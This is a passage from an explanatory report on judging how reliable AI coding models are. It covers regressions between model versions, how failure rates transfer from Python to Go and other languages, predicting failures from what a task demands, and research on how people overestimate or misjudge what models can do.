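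Poor detection is a more serious problem, because it can lead the developer to relax inspection where the code is worst. If one Go change in three is faulty and the developer detects a tenth of the faults, as assumed earlier, they will reject only about 1 percent of sessions and have about a 90 percent chance of accepting ten in a row. For the Python code, with perfect detection, that chance is only 43 percent, so the worse code is much more likely to qualify for reduced inspection. The 2026 ISO standard has a clause on inspection errors, but a developer who hardly reads Go should not use these rules for Go code unless they first find a way to detect more defects.

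### How much a model changes between versions

A change in the model, the instructions, the tools or the kind of task can make a record of reviews less relevant.

In spring 2026, Claude Code got worse for some users because of three changes to the software around the model. One introduced a bug in idle sessions. Another lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March, which Anthropic reversed on 7 April. The third, on 16 April, added an instruction to keep answers short, which Anthropic withdrew four days later because it had hurt coding quality. Weeks of internal tests had found no problem with the instruction, but a broader set later showed a 3 percent drop for two models. InfoQ (2026) also reports an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files, which found that the tool had shifted from researching before it edited to editing first. Anthropic's account describes similar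 symptoms but does not confirm everything in the audit.

The developer would probably not have noticed a 3 percent drop. If the drop meant three more failures in every 100 changes, the expected number of failures in 40 reviews would rise from 4 to about 5. Reliably detecting that difference would take around 1,800 reviews before the drop and another 1,800 after it.

A new version of a model can also fail at things the old one did well, even if it is better on average. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked successive versions of small open models the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 percentage points higher than Llama 3. It was reliably better on 11 percent of the questions and reliably worse on 10 percent. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, doing better on 15 percent of the questions and worse on 13 percent, though chance could account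 for the number that got worse. Llama 3.1 did worse in physics and Qwen 3 did worse in law, while both improved in economics and psychology. Someone who used a model for only one subject could have gotten worse results after an update that raised the overall score.

The same thing happens with code. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of successive small open models on two sets of short Python tasks. In every pair, the new version failed at least 8 percent of the tasks that the old version had solved in one set, and at least 5 percent in the other. One task was to count the collisions when n cars driving one way meet n cars driving the other. The older Qwen model correctly returned n × n, but the newer one returned n × (n − 1) / 2.

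Sheng and Lu found only weak evidence that the old model's low confidence predicts which coding tasks an update will break. The AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. The developer therefore cannot safely recheck only the tasks that seemed difficult before.

Both studies used models far smaller than the ones most developers use for work, and each model in the code study answered only once. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) tested seven hosted Claude models, but on only 25 coding prompts. Database and login functions were fairly stable across models, while tasks that required a strict data format varied more. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test of safe encoding the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change to the service, but randomness in the model's output could also explain the difference.

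### Giving old reviews less weight

The developer can still use the 40 old reviews after an update. The prior in a beta-binomial calculation can include earlier evidence about a model, as *Don't Pass@k* (2025) points out, so the developer can include the old reviews at reduced weight. At half weight, 4 failures in 40 become 2 in 20. The average estimate rises from 12 to 14 percent, and the 95 percent interval widens to about 3–30 percent.

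New reviews then count in full. Suppose the next 20 changes contain five failures. Adding them to the discounted record gives 7 failures in 40 and an average estimate of 19 percent. With the old reviews at full weight, the total would be 9 in 60 and the estimate 16 percent. If the next 20 contain one failure instead, the discounted estimate falls to just under 10 percent. Discounting lets the estimate move faster in either direction, which is useful because an update can make the model better or worse.

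How much weight to give the old evidence is a matter of judgement. A weight of one half might suit a new set of tools or a substantial change to the instructions, and a quarter might suit a new version of the model. For a model from a different company, the developer should probably start again. The developer should choose the weights before seeing the new results, or they will be tempted to keep the old evidence only when they like it.

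Longer tasks need an adjustment as well as a discount, because the failure rate rises fairly predictably with length. If the developer starts asking for changes three times as long, and each third is as likely to contain a defect as a whole change was before, the failure rate rises from 10 percent to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. The true figure could be lower if defects tend to occur together, or higher if the parts are hard to combine.

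### Rerunning a fixed set of past tasks

The developer could keep about 20 of the 40 Python tasks and rerun them after each update, which would reveal changes in the model sooner than waiting for new failures. To automate most of the marking, they would save each task's exact request, a copy of the project from before the task, and tests for the behaviour they want, including tests that catch the four known defects.

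One run of each task isn't enough. When Cacioli compared the two Llama versions using one answer per question, the comparison missed 42 percent of the questions on which performance had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were not reliable. Three runs per question would have given fairly consistent results, at least on that benchmark.

The developer should also run the set several times before any update, as a baseline. Chance may have caused some of the four failures and some of the successes. If the developer compared the new version only with the original results, the tasks that failed would tend to show improvement and the ones that succeeded would tend to show decline, even if the model's reliability had not changed.

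Chishti and colleagues recommend grouping the tasks by risk and holding back an update if any group falls below its threshold. In their example, database code must pass more than 95 percent of its tests, and security tests must show no violations. They say they chose the thresholds in their trial by intuition. A developer often cannot hold back an update to a hosted service but can return to normal or tightened inspection when a group does badly.

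A set of 20 tasks will reveal only large changes. If the new version still solves all 20, then by the rule of three, up to 15 percent of similar tasks could have broken. According to InfoQ, Anthropic's tests were too narrow to catch the 3 percent drop, so a clean rerun is not a good reason to give the old reviews full weight again. The developer should also replace some of the tasks as their work changes, because a model that still writes short database functions well may have become worse at the longer jobs they now give it.

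## How far reliability carries over between programming languages

All 40 of the developer's reviews were of Python code. To use them to judge the model's work on the Go service, the developer needs to know how much more often the model fails at similar work in Go. The cleanest way to measure this is to give a model the same problems in both languages and mark the answers with the same tests.

### The same problems in twelve languages

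*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) extends LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,055 programming-contest problems that tests models only in Python, to twelve languages. Some of the problems came with Python code for the model to complete, which would have needed a separate version for every language. The researchers converted these so that the program reads and prints text. Each test is then an input, such as "5 2", and the expected output, such as "10", so it works for a program in any language. The model's instructions also stay the same, except for the name of the language.

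The researchers tested 24 models, counting two of them twice because they ran at two levels of reasoning effort. The models could not compile or run their solutions. Each model's score is the percentage of its solutions that passed every test, averaged over ten runs. The main comparison uses only problems published between February and May 2025, because many of the models could have been trained on older ones.

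| Model | Python | C++ | Java | Go | Rust | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 71.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking-2507 | 74.0 | 75.8 | 73.9 | 56.7 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 55.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 | 55.3 | 56.0 | 42.1 | 40.1 | 35.6 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 11.5 | 2.8 | 6.0 |

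The 24 models averaged about 48 percent in Python, 44 percent in Java and C++, and 33 percent in Go. No model scored higher in Go than in Python. But the three strongest models all scored slightly higher in C++ than in Python.

The size of the drop varies widely between models. GPT-OSS-120B lost about one point between Python and Go, while OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B lost 53. The Nemotron model ranked fourth of the 24 in Python, ahead of GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, but 22nd in Go, where GPT-OSS-20B ranked second. A developer who chose between these two by their Python scores would have picked the much worse one for the Go service.

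Such reversals are rare. The rank correlation between the Python and Go scores is 0.64 across all 24 models. Most of the disagreement comes from four models, two from Nvidia's Nemotron family and two that DeepSeek made by training smaller Qwen models on the output of its R1 model. Without those four, the correlation is 0.94.

The results cover only open-weight models released no later than August 2025, so they leave out the hosted models that most developers use. The steps between the published scores imply that the main comparison had only 131 problems. The error ranges that Ivanova and colleagues report cover variation between runs but not the chance effect of which problems were in the set. They also list GPT-OSS's training cutoff as August 2025, after the problems came out. The real cutoff was presumably earlier, because OpenAI released the model that month. If it wasn't, the model's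 even scores could partly reflect problems it had already seen.

### Turning a gap into a forecast

The failure rate the developer sees in the model's Python work differs from any of these models' failure rates on contest problems, so the developer needs a way to adjust the gap between languages for a different starting rate. Multiplying failure rates doesn't work, because doubling a 60 percent failure rate would give 120 percent.

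Odds avoid this problem. The odds of failure are the number of failures for each success, or p / (1 − p) for a failure rate of p. The transfer gap is the number by which these odds are multiplied when the model moves from the baseline language to the target language. If the transfer gap is k, the failure rate in the target language is

k × p / (1 − p + k × p)

After allowing for missed defects, the developer estimated that about one Python change in six is faulty. That is one failure for every five successes, so the odds of failure are 0.2. A transfer gap of 2.5 multiplies those odds to 0.5 in Go, which means one change in three is faulty. This matches the failure rate assumed for Go earlier. If only one Python change in ten were faulty, the gap would have to be 4.5 to give the same result.

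| Transfer gap | Go failure rate if Python's is 1 in 6 | Go failure rate if Python's is 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 23% | 14% |
| 2.5 | 33% | 22% |
| 4 | 44% | 31% |
| 6 | 55% | 40% |

You can calculate a real transfer gap from any pair of published scores. Qwen3-235B-Thinking-2507 failed 26.0 percent of the time in Python (odds of 0.35) and 43.3 percent in Go (odds of 0.76), so its gap is 0.76 divided by 0.35, or about 2.2. The same calculation gives 1.1 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, 1.6 for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and 14 for OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B.

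The median gap across the 24 models is about 1.6. Twenty of them fall between 1 and 2.5, and the four that upset the ranking fall between about 5 and 14. For a capable general model, then, a gap between 1 and 2.5 is a reasonable starting point for Go. If one in six of the model's Python changes is faulty, that range implies that between 17 and 33 percent of its Go changes are faulty.

The uncertainty in the Python record widens this range further. The 95 percent interval for the Python failure rate runs from about 4 to about 23 percent. Combining the low end with a gap of 1 and the high end with a gap of 2.5 gives Go failure rates from 4 to 43 percent, before allowing for missed defects. Even this wide range is useful for some decisions. If an escaped defect takes 3,000 minutes to deal with, a failure rate of only 4 percent justifies careful checking, provided that the check can find the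 defects.

A model's gap between Python and one language is a poor guide to its gap between Python and another. For the same Qwen model, the gap is 1.0 for Java and 3.1 for Rust. For GPT-OSS-120B, Rust is no harder than Python, but the gap for Scala is 2.1.

Newer versions of a model do not necessarily have smaller gaps either. The 2507 update improved Qwen3-235B from 58.9 to 74.0 percent in Python but only from 48.7 to 56.7 percent in Go, and the model's transfer gap grew from 1.5 to 2.2. A developer who looked only at the Python results would have overestimated the improvement in Go.

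### When the gap changes with the task

The benchmark results suggest that the transfer gap differs between easy and hard work, but the formula uses the same gap for both. On all 1,055 problems, which include older ones, Qwen3-235B-Thinking-2507 scored 85.6 percent in Python and 60.0 percent in Go. That is a transfer gap of 4.0, nearly twice its gap on the recent problems. Qwen3-32B's gap is 1.9 on the recent problems and 3.3 on the full set.

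Training may explain some of this. Ivanova and colleagues found that scores fell for problems published after the models' training cutoffs, which suggests the models had been trained on some of the older problems. If most of the solutions in the training data were in Python, they would have raised the Python scores more than the Go scores.

It could also happen if some failures come from Go itself rather than the difficulty of the problem. On the recent problems, the Qwen model's Go score was 77 percent of its Python score, as if 23 percent of the solutions that would have worked in Python failed in Go. If that ratio held, a model that fails 10 percent of the time in Python would fail 1 − 0.9 × 0.77, or about 31 percent of the time, in Go. The transfer gap of 2.2 predicts only 19 percent. Both calculations fit the same two scores, but they disagree most when the Python failure rate is low,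 which is when a developer is most likely to trust the model.

Extra attempts had the opposite effect. When the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of ten attempts passed, the Qwen model solved 87.0 percent in Python and 84.0 percent in Go, and the transfer gap fell to about 1.3. The model could evidently write a correct Go program for most of these problems, but less consistently than in Python. For OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, ten attempts raised the Go score only to 39.7 percent, compared with 84.0 percent in Python, so inconsistency accounted for less of its failure in Go.

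This only helps someone who can tell which attempt is right, which the benchmark does with hidden tests. A coding agent that can run the Go compiler will also correct many mistakes that counted as failures here, which should make the transfer gap smaller in everyday use. But contest programs do not use databases, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model ignores database errors. It also does not test connecting to other services or working on existing code, so the gap for a real Go service could be larger or smaller than for contest problems.

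The developer could measure the gap on their own kind of work by having the model do the same tasks in both languages, but even 40 tasks would give only a rough answer. If the model failed 4 tasks in Python and 10 in Go, the estimated transfer gap would be 3. Its 95 percent interval would run from about 0.9 to 10, treating the results in the two languages as independent. Published gaps based on hundreds of answers are therefore a useful starting point, even though the tasks are different.

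### Why some languages are harder

The usual explanation for models' better performance in Python is that they were trained on more Python than any other language. Ivanova and colleagues also suggest this and expect that more training on other languages would help, but they did not train any models to test this. The scores fit the explanation only loosely. In the popularity figures they collected, Go ranks third on GitHub and C++ fifth, but models did much better in C++. Scala ranks just above Kotlin, yet GPT-OSS-120B scored 54.1 percent in Scala and 71.0 percent in Kotlin.

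The amount of training on similar problems may matter more than the total amount of code in a language. Programmers often use C++ and Java in contests, so a model may have seen many more solutions to such problems in those languages than in Go. Judging by the four models with the largest gaps, specialised training in one language may also improve performance in others much less. Ivanova and colleagues describe the two Nemotron models as lacking explicit training in multiple languages. If so, practice at solving problems in Python improved their Python scores much more than their Go scores. This is an inference from comparing finished models that differ in many ways.

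A model might do better in a language that resembles a common one, because it can reuse what it has learned, but it might also carry over habits that do not fit. The ignored database error in the Go service might be a Python habit of this kind, though no experiment here tested that explanation.

The evidence that compiler strictness contributes to the gaps between languages is more direct. Ivanova and colleagues sorted the failures by type and found far more compilation errors, such as missing imports and mismatched types, in Go, Rust, Java and C++ than in Python. Programs in Go, Java and C# also crashed more often while reading their input. But wrong answers were the most common failure in almost every language. Strictness also cannot be the main reason for the gaps, because the best models did as well in C++ and Java, which have strict compilers, as in Python.

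The developer would see a compilation error immediately, and the model could usually try to fix it, so these errors make Go look riskier in the benchmark than it is for someone who always compiles code before accepting it.

Libraries and languages also change after a model's training ends, and the model may keep writing code for the old version. This seems likely to cause trouble in real projects, but contest problems can't measure it because they need few libraries. The reverse may have happened in the benchmark. An appendix lists Scala 2.11.8, released in 2016, so a model could have lost points for writing modern Scala that the old compiler rejects. The same appendix lists Java 8, while the main text lists Java 21. Some of the gaps between languages may therefore come from the testing software, though the Go version was reasonably recent.

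All twelve languages are fairly popular, so a transfer gap of 2.5 may be too low for a rare language such as COBOL, where the models tested in *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* did badly.

### Code in the wrong language

Sometimes a model writes code in a different language from the one the user asked for. For example, when asked for a Java function to find the last two digits of a factorial, CodeLlama wrote one in Python.

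In *Programming Language Confusion*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2025) measured how often models write code in a different language from the one requested. They collected about 75,000 programs in 16 languages from ten models and used an automatic detector to identify the language of each. On BabelCode, a set of short tasks in 13 languages, the share of programs in the right language ranged from 74 percent for StarCoder2-15B to 98 percent for Qwen2.5-14B. Models specialised in code did not always do better than general ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general model, got 94 percent, while CodeLlama, a code model, got 87 percent.

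When models used the wrong language, they most often switched to Python or to a language that looks like the one they were supposed to use, such as Java instead of C#. The resulting code was usually valid in that language. Moumoula and colleagues attribute this pattern to the large amount of Python in the training data, which is plausible, but they didn't examine or vary that data.

Naming the language explicitly in the prompt seems to prevent most of the switching. On a benchmark whose prompts included language keywords, eight of the ten models used the right language about 99 percent of the time or more. The tasks differed from those in BabelCode, so the keywords may not explain all of the improvement. When translating code from one language to another, every model used the right language more than 98 percent of the time. At that level, the remaining errors could be mistakes by the detector,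 which was right 98.2 percent of the time.

Compressing a model made switching more common. Developers who run a model on their own computer often use a quantized version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. On BabelCode, all four quantized models that Moumoula and colleagues tested did worse than the full versions, and StarCoder2 fell from 74 to 52 percent. The researchers conclude that quantization increases confusion across all tasks, but their figures include exceptions. In one, on LiveCodeBench with no language named in the prompt, the full version of Mistral-7B used Python 67 percent of the time and the quantized version almost 100 percent.

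These are small or older models, and a developer who asks a current hosted model for Go will probably get Go. If not, the compiler will reject the program, so a complete switch to another language is unlikely to cause a defect that goes unnoticed. Go code that follows Python habits is harder to notice, and because the study's detector would count it as Go, the study doesn't show how common it is.

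### Predicting success from what a task demands

A task's difficulty depends on more than its programming language. The developer's 40 Python changes might all have been routine, while the Go service includes payment logic that would be hard for the model in any language. Multiplying the odds from the routine work by a transfer gap would then underestimate the failure rate.

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the difficulty of a task from its subject. It gives instructions for rating a question on 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and finding the relevant information, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it requires. GPT-4o used these instructions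 to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings of a sample of them agreed well with those of five people.

The researchers also gave the questions to 15 models and estimated each model's ability on every scale. A model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning is expected to solve half of the questions that need level 4 in logical reasoning and no higher level on the other scales, so it cannot be relied on at level 4.

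One example shows why comparing a model's abilities with the levels a task needs is more informative than an average score. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored 90.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 13.3 percent on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem needs levels of 2, 1 and 0 in these abilities, while hard OlymMATH problems need levels around 4 and sometimes 5. A user who had seen only the model's excellent results on the school problems could have inferred almost nothing about how it would do on the olympiad ones.

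The researchers trained a simple statistical program on the ratings and the model's past results to predict whether the model would answer a given question correctly. The table shows the program's average AUROC and calibration error.

| Questions to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 | 0.02 |
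| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 0.04 |

The predictions remain useful on unfamiliar material but become less accurate the further that material is from the record. Predicting from a model's average score, as most people would, gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. The predictions are also more accurate than most of the self-assessments described earlier, although the questions were different and much of the advantage may come from recognising hard questions.

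In the preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), the AUROC on benchmarks left out of the training data fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The researchers attribute some of this drop to a shortage of questions hard enough for the strongest models. Most people now use models stronger than those tested, so predicting their failures would need even harder questions.

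None of the 20 benchmarks tests writing code, and none of the scales covers knowledge of a programming language, so the developer cannot use the trained program for Go. They could use a similar method, though. They could roughly rate each Python change by how much reasoning it needed, how unusual it was and how large it was, then compare each Go task with the Python changes that had similar ratings. If no Python change resembles the payment logic, the developer has no good starting point in the record for judging it, whatever the size of the transfer gap.

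### A strong model can still be uneven

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. When researchers analyse many scores together, a single underlying factor, which might be taken for general ability, often accounts for a large share of the differences between models. Zhou and colleagues warn that such factors depend heavily on which models and benchmarks are in the analysis. For example, a collection that includes both tiny and very large models tends to produce a strong general factor, because the large ones are better at nearly everything.

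Even with a very strong general factor, a model could be better in some areas than in others. Without the four unusual models, the remaining 20 in the Multi-LCB comparison ranked in almost the same order in Python and Go, but they scored 10 points lower in Go on average. The correlation of 0.94 compares models with one another, so the developer can use it to help choose between two of them. They can't use it to estimate how often the chosen model will fail in Go, because every model could fail twice as often there without changing the order.

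Zhou and colleagues also found that the abilities they measured were uneven within each model. Larger models had more knowledge, and reasoning models were better at logic and mathematics. Small models trained on the output of a reasoning model gained much of its reasoning ability but had less knowledge. The comparison of programming languages also included two of these small models, the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, whose transfer gaps from Python to Go were about 6 and 5. Good reasoning combined with poor knowledge of Go would explain such gaps, but nobody has tested these models for that combination.

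### Outside programming

A lawyer who wants help with chemistry is in a similar position to the Python developer. The best evidence that a model's record carries over between such distant fields is the AUROC of 0.75 on benchmarks left out of the training data, since those benchmarks cover subjects including law-school admission tests, medicine, chemistry and mathematics. That score supports using a model's results in one subject to predict its results in another, if the user takes the demands of the tasks into account.

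A transfer gap is much harder to estimate between fields such as law and chemistry than between programming languages. GPT-4o answered 81.6 percent of questions correctly on the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and 27.2 percent on ChemLLMBench, a set of chemistry tasks. Its odds of a correct answer were about 12 times higher on the LSAT, but the chemistry tasks may be harder. Ivanova and colleagues could limit differences in difficulty by setting the same problem in Python and Go and using the same tests, but a legal argument has no equivalent in chemistry.

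The ratings suggest that reasoning carries over better than knowledge. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored about the same on the easier part of OlymMATH (61.8 percent) as on GPQA's science questions (59.1 percent). The science questions needed less reasoning but more knowledge of natural and applied sciences. The lawyer's record might therefore be a fair guide to whether the model can follow a chemical argument, but a poor guide to whether it gets boiling points right.

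## How people extrapolate from the answers they have seen

Few users calculate a transfer gap. A lawyer who has seen a model summarise contracts well relies on a feeling about how it will do at chemistry. Researchers have begun to measure how people form these expectations, mostly by showing them one of a model's answers and asking how well they think the model will answer another question.

### When a better model gives worse results

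Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the human generalization function. They write it as

b(x | x′, f)

Here f is the model, x′ is a question whose answer the person has seen, and x is a question they have not yet asked. The person's belief that the model will answer x correctly is b, a number from 0 to 1. Before they see any answer, that belief is b(x | f). If the developer gives a Go change a 70 percent chance of being sound, and raises that to 80 percent after watching the model write a good Python function, their belief has changed by 0.10.

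These beliefs affect how well a model performs in practice, because users mostly give it questions they expect it to get right, whereas a benchmark uses the same questions for every model.

Suppose one model can answer every arithmetic question and nothing else. A second can answer every arithmetic and multivariable calculus question but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The second is at least as good as the first on every question. But someone who tries the first soon sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic, so all its answers are right. Someone who tries the second may conclude that it is good at mathematics and give it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong.

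Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models where one is at least as good on every question, unless one of them gets everything right or everything wrong. The reversal is in the error rate on the questions people choose to ask. The second model also solved calculus problems that the first user had to solve some other way, so it could still be more useful if wrong answers are easy to catch.

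### How much one answer changes people's minds

To measure the function, Vafa and colleagues recruited people online and gave each 15 pairs of questions. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered the other, and revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

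For most pairs chosen at random, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs as the survey went on. They collected 18,972 examples, counting each of the 492 test pairs judged by at least eight people as one example.

BERT achieved an AUROC of 0.81 in predicting whether people would change their estimates, compared with 0.60 for a formula that used only whether the first answer was right. People's generalizations are evidently regular enough to predict from the text of the questions.

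Seeing a model make an error changed people's beliefs about its other answers more often than seeing it succeed. Across 10,000 random question pairs, BERT predicted an average 0.46 chance of a change after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one, and the survey data had the same pattern. Both figures may be too high because BERT was trained on a survey with extra belief-changing pairs, so the difference between them is more reliable than either figure. In one example, people who saw a model get a basic question about colour right would probably not change their minds about whether it could answer a hard chemistry question, but they were more likely to if it got the colour question wrong.

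The researchers then asked how well people's beliefs would match the performance of eight real models. They used BERT's predictions in place of people, and scored each model by how much people would believe its right answers and doubt its wrong ones. The score also depends on how cautious the user is. If relying on a wrong answer costs α times as much as relying on a right one gains, it makes sense to rely on the model only when the chance of a right answer is at least

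α / (1 + α)

With equal stakes, α is 1 and the threshold is 50 percent. At a threshold of 99 percent, α is 99, so wrong answers dominate the score. The table gives the scores for five of the models, where higher is better.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
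| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50 percent threshold and worst at 99 percent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. At the 99 percent threshold, the score is almost exactly people's average doubt about the answers a model gets wrong. The figures imply that people would give GPT-4 a little over a 60 percent chance of being right on questions it gets wrong, and would give Alpaca nearly the same. The difference is one or two percentage points, based on 500 sampled pairs, so it could be chance. GPT-4's lower error rate also has almost no effect on its score. If people trust two models' wrong answers equally, a model that gets 60 questions in 100 wrong misleads them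 three times as often as one that gets 20 wrong, but the two have nearly the same score.

The models also date from 2023 or earlier, and BERT's predictions may not match what people would expect of a current model. No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models. The calculus example is still a good reason to find out where a model's abilities stop, but the scores are only weak evidence that stronger models cause more trouble in practice.

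### Assuming that what is hard for people is hard for a model

People judge one another partly by the difficulty of what they get right and wrong. Suppose an employer thinks a new programmer is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong programmers complete 98 percent of easy tasks and 60 percent of hard ones, and weak programmers complete 80 percent and 10 percent. Completing a hard task raises the chance that the new programmer is strong from 50 to 86 percent, but completing an easy one raises it only to 55 percent. Failing an easy task lowers the chance from 50 to 9 percent, but failing a hard one lowers it only to 31 percent.

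This reasoning works if the same tasks are easy or hard for everyone. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people apply it to AI and use human difficulty to do so, a habit they call human projection. In their model, the difficulty a person expects a task to have for an AI is

λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI)

where λ runs from 0, for someone who ignores human difficulty, to 1, for someone who relies on it completely.

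They tested this with 414 multiple-choice questions from school mathematics tests, defining a question's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent for the average person. It failed about as many of the easy questions as the hard ones, so how hard people found a question did not predict whether ChatGPT would answer it correctly.

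On average, participants gave ChatGPT about a 90 percent chance of answering the easiest questions correctly and 65 percent for the hardest, so they overestimated it on the easiest and underestimated it on the hardest. Their estimates fell with difficulty about half as steeply as other participants' estimates for a random person. But the most optimistic tenth of those judging people gave estimates almost identical to the ones for ChatGPT. Participants seem to have thought of ChatGPT much like a person who is very good at mathematics.

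Dreyfuss and Raux then showed participants ChatGPT's result on one question and asked them to reconsider their estimate for another. A success on a question that 87 percent of people fail raised their estimates by about 13 points more than a success on one that 7 percent fail. A failure on an easy question lowered their estimates by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Neither difference was justified here, because ChatGPT's success did not depend on how hard a question was for people.

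Projecting human difficulty onto AI can also make people use it for everything or for nothing. Suppose a company uses an AI only for hard tasks, where it succeeds 66 percent of the time and people succeed 23 percent. A manager who fully projects this way will conclude that the AI is more able than people and must therefore beat them at easy tasks too. If people succeed at 78 percent of the easy tasks and the AI at only 66 percent, moving those tasks to the AI makes the results worse.

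*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes how researchers, too, may see a model give humanlike answers and expect its performance to carry over to related tasks as a person's would. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) suggests that people may forgive a vision system more readily for missing someone in poor light than in plain view.

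### Models still fail at easy tasks

In a broader study, how hard people found a question was a better guide to whether models would get it right. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and transforming information, such as reformatting a list. They rated each question from 0 to 100 by how likely people thought an average person was to fail it. With a few exceptions, models got fewer questions right as the rating rose. The additions ran from one-digit to hundred-digit numbers, a much wider range of difficulty than in school mathematics, which may be why the two studies disagree.

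But the models were rarely reliable, even on easy questions. No LLaMA model got 60 percent right at the lowest level of difficulty. The main exception was GPT-4 in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Overall, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on the easy ones. A person who has watched a model add 50-digit numbers correctly will reasonably expect it to add 3,913 and 92, and may not check the result.

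Newer models also declined to answer less often. Early models often produced something nobody could take for an answer, which made their limits obvious. Later models more often gave plausible wrong answers, and they were not consistently more likely to decline hard questions than easy ones.

These models date from 2023 or earlier, and the study left out models that use tools or reason at length. In a companion document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those examples show that newer models still failed in these ways, but not how often. Current models may well do so far less often.

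Projection makes a mistake like the ignored database error easy for the developer to miss. Checking an error value is one of the first things people learn in Go, so someone who has seen the model solve an intricate problem in Python will expect it to get this right.

### Expecting one general ability

The developer's Go service contains several kinds of work, so it matters whether people can learn that a model is good at one subject and bad at another. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of another player, who was either a person or an AI. The researchers had chosen AI systems that scored about as well as the people on each topic, so any difference in the estimates came from what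 participants believed about AI.

A third of the participants never learned the real scores. In this group, those judging an AI gave it a score out of 12 that was 3.0 points higher than their own, while those judging another person gave that person only 0.8 points more than themselves.

The other participants saw the real scores after every set and came to see the other player as better at some topics than others. But they expected an AI's abilities in the four topics to be much more closely correlated than a person's, even though the real scores were about equally uneven for both. After 16 sets, their estimates for each topic were still too close to the player's overall average.

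For example, after the weaker AI systems did poorly overall in the first round, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics. Their estimates for mathematics and video games had already been too low on average, so the change made them less accurate.

The study took place in January 2023 with early language models, and it used trivia rather than skilled work. But people now use a single chatbot for nearly everything, which might further strengthen the belief that a model has one general ability. The belief is partly right, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. It misleads people when they use it to judge a model in a subject where they have seen no results, as the developer would by assuming that the model's payment code is as good as its routine database code.

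### When nobody marks the answers

In all these extrapolation experiments, the researchers told participants whether an answer was right or how many answers were right. Most users have to judge the answers themselves, and they tend to overrate them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared a model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, with the confidence of people who had read the answer and an ordinary explanation of it. People's calibration error was much larger. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

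Zhou and colleagues asked people to mark models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question. Participants often marked wrong answers as correct, even on hard questions where they had reason to be suspicious. They were reliable enough only on easy additions and a fairly wide range of anagrams, which are both simple to check. Most participants were not experts in the subjects.

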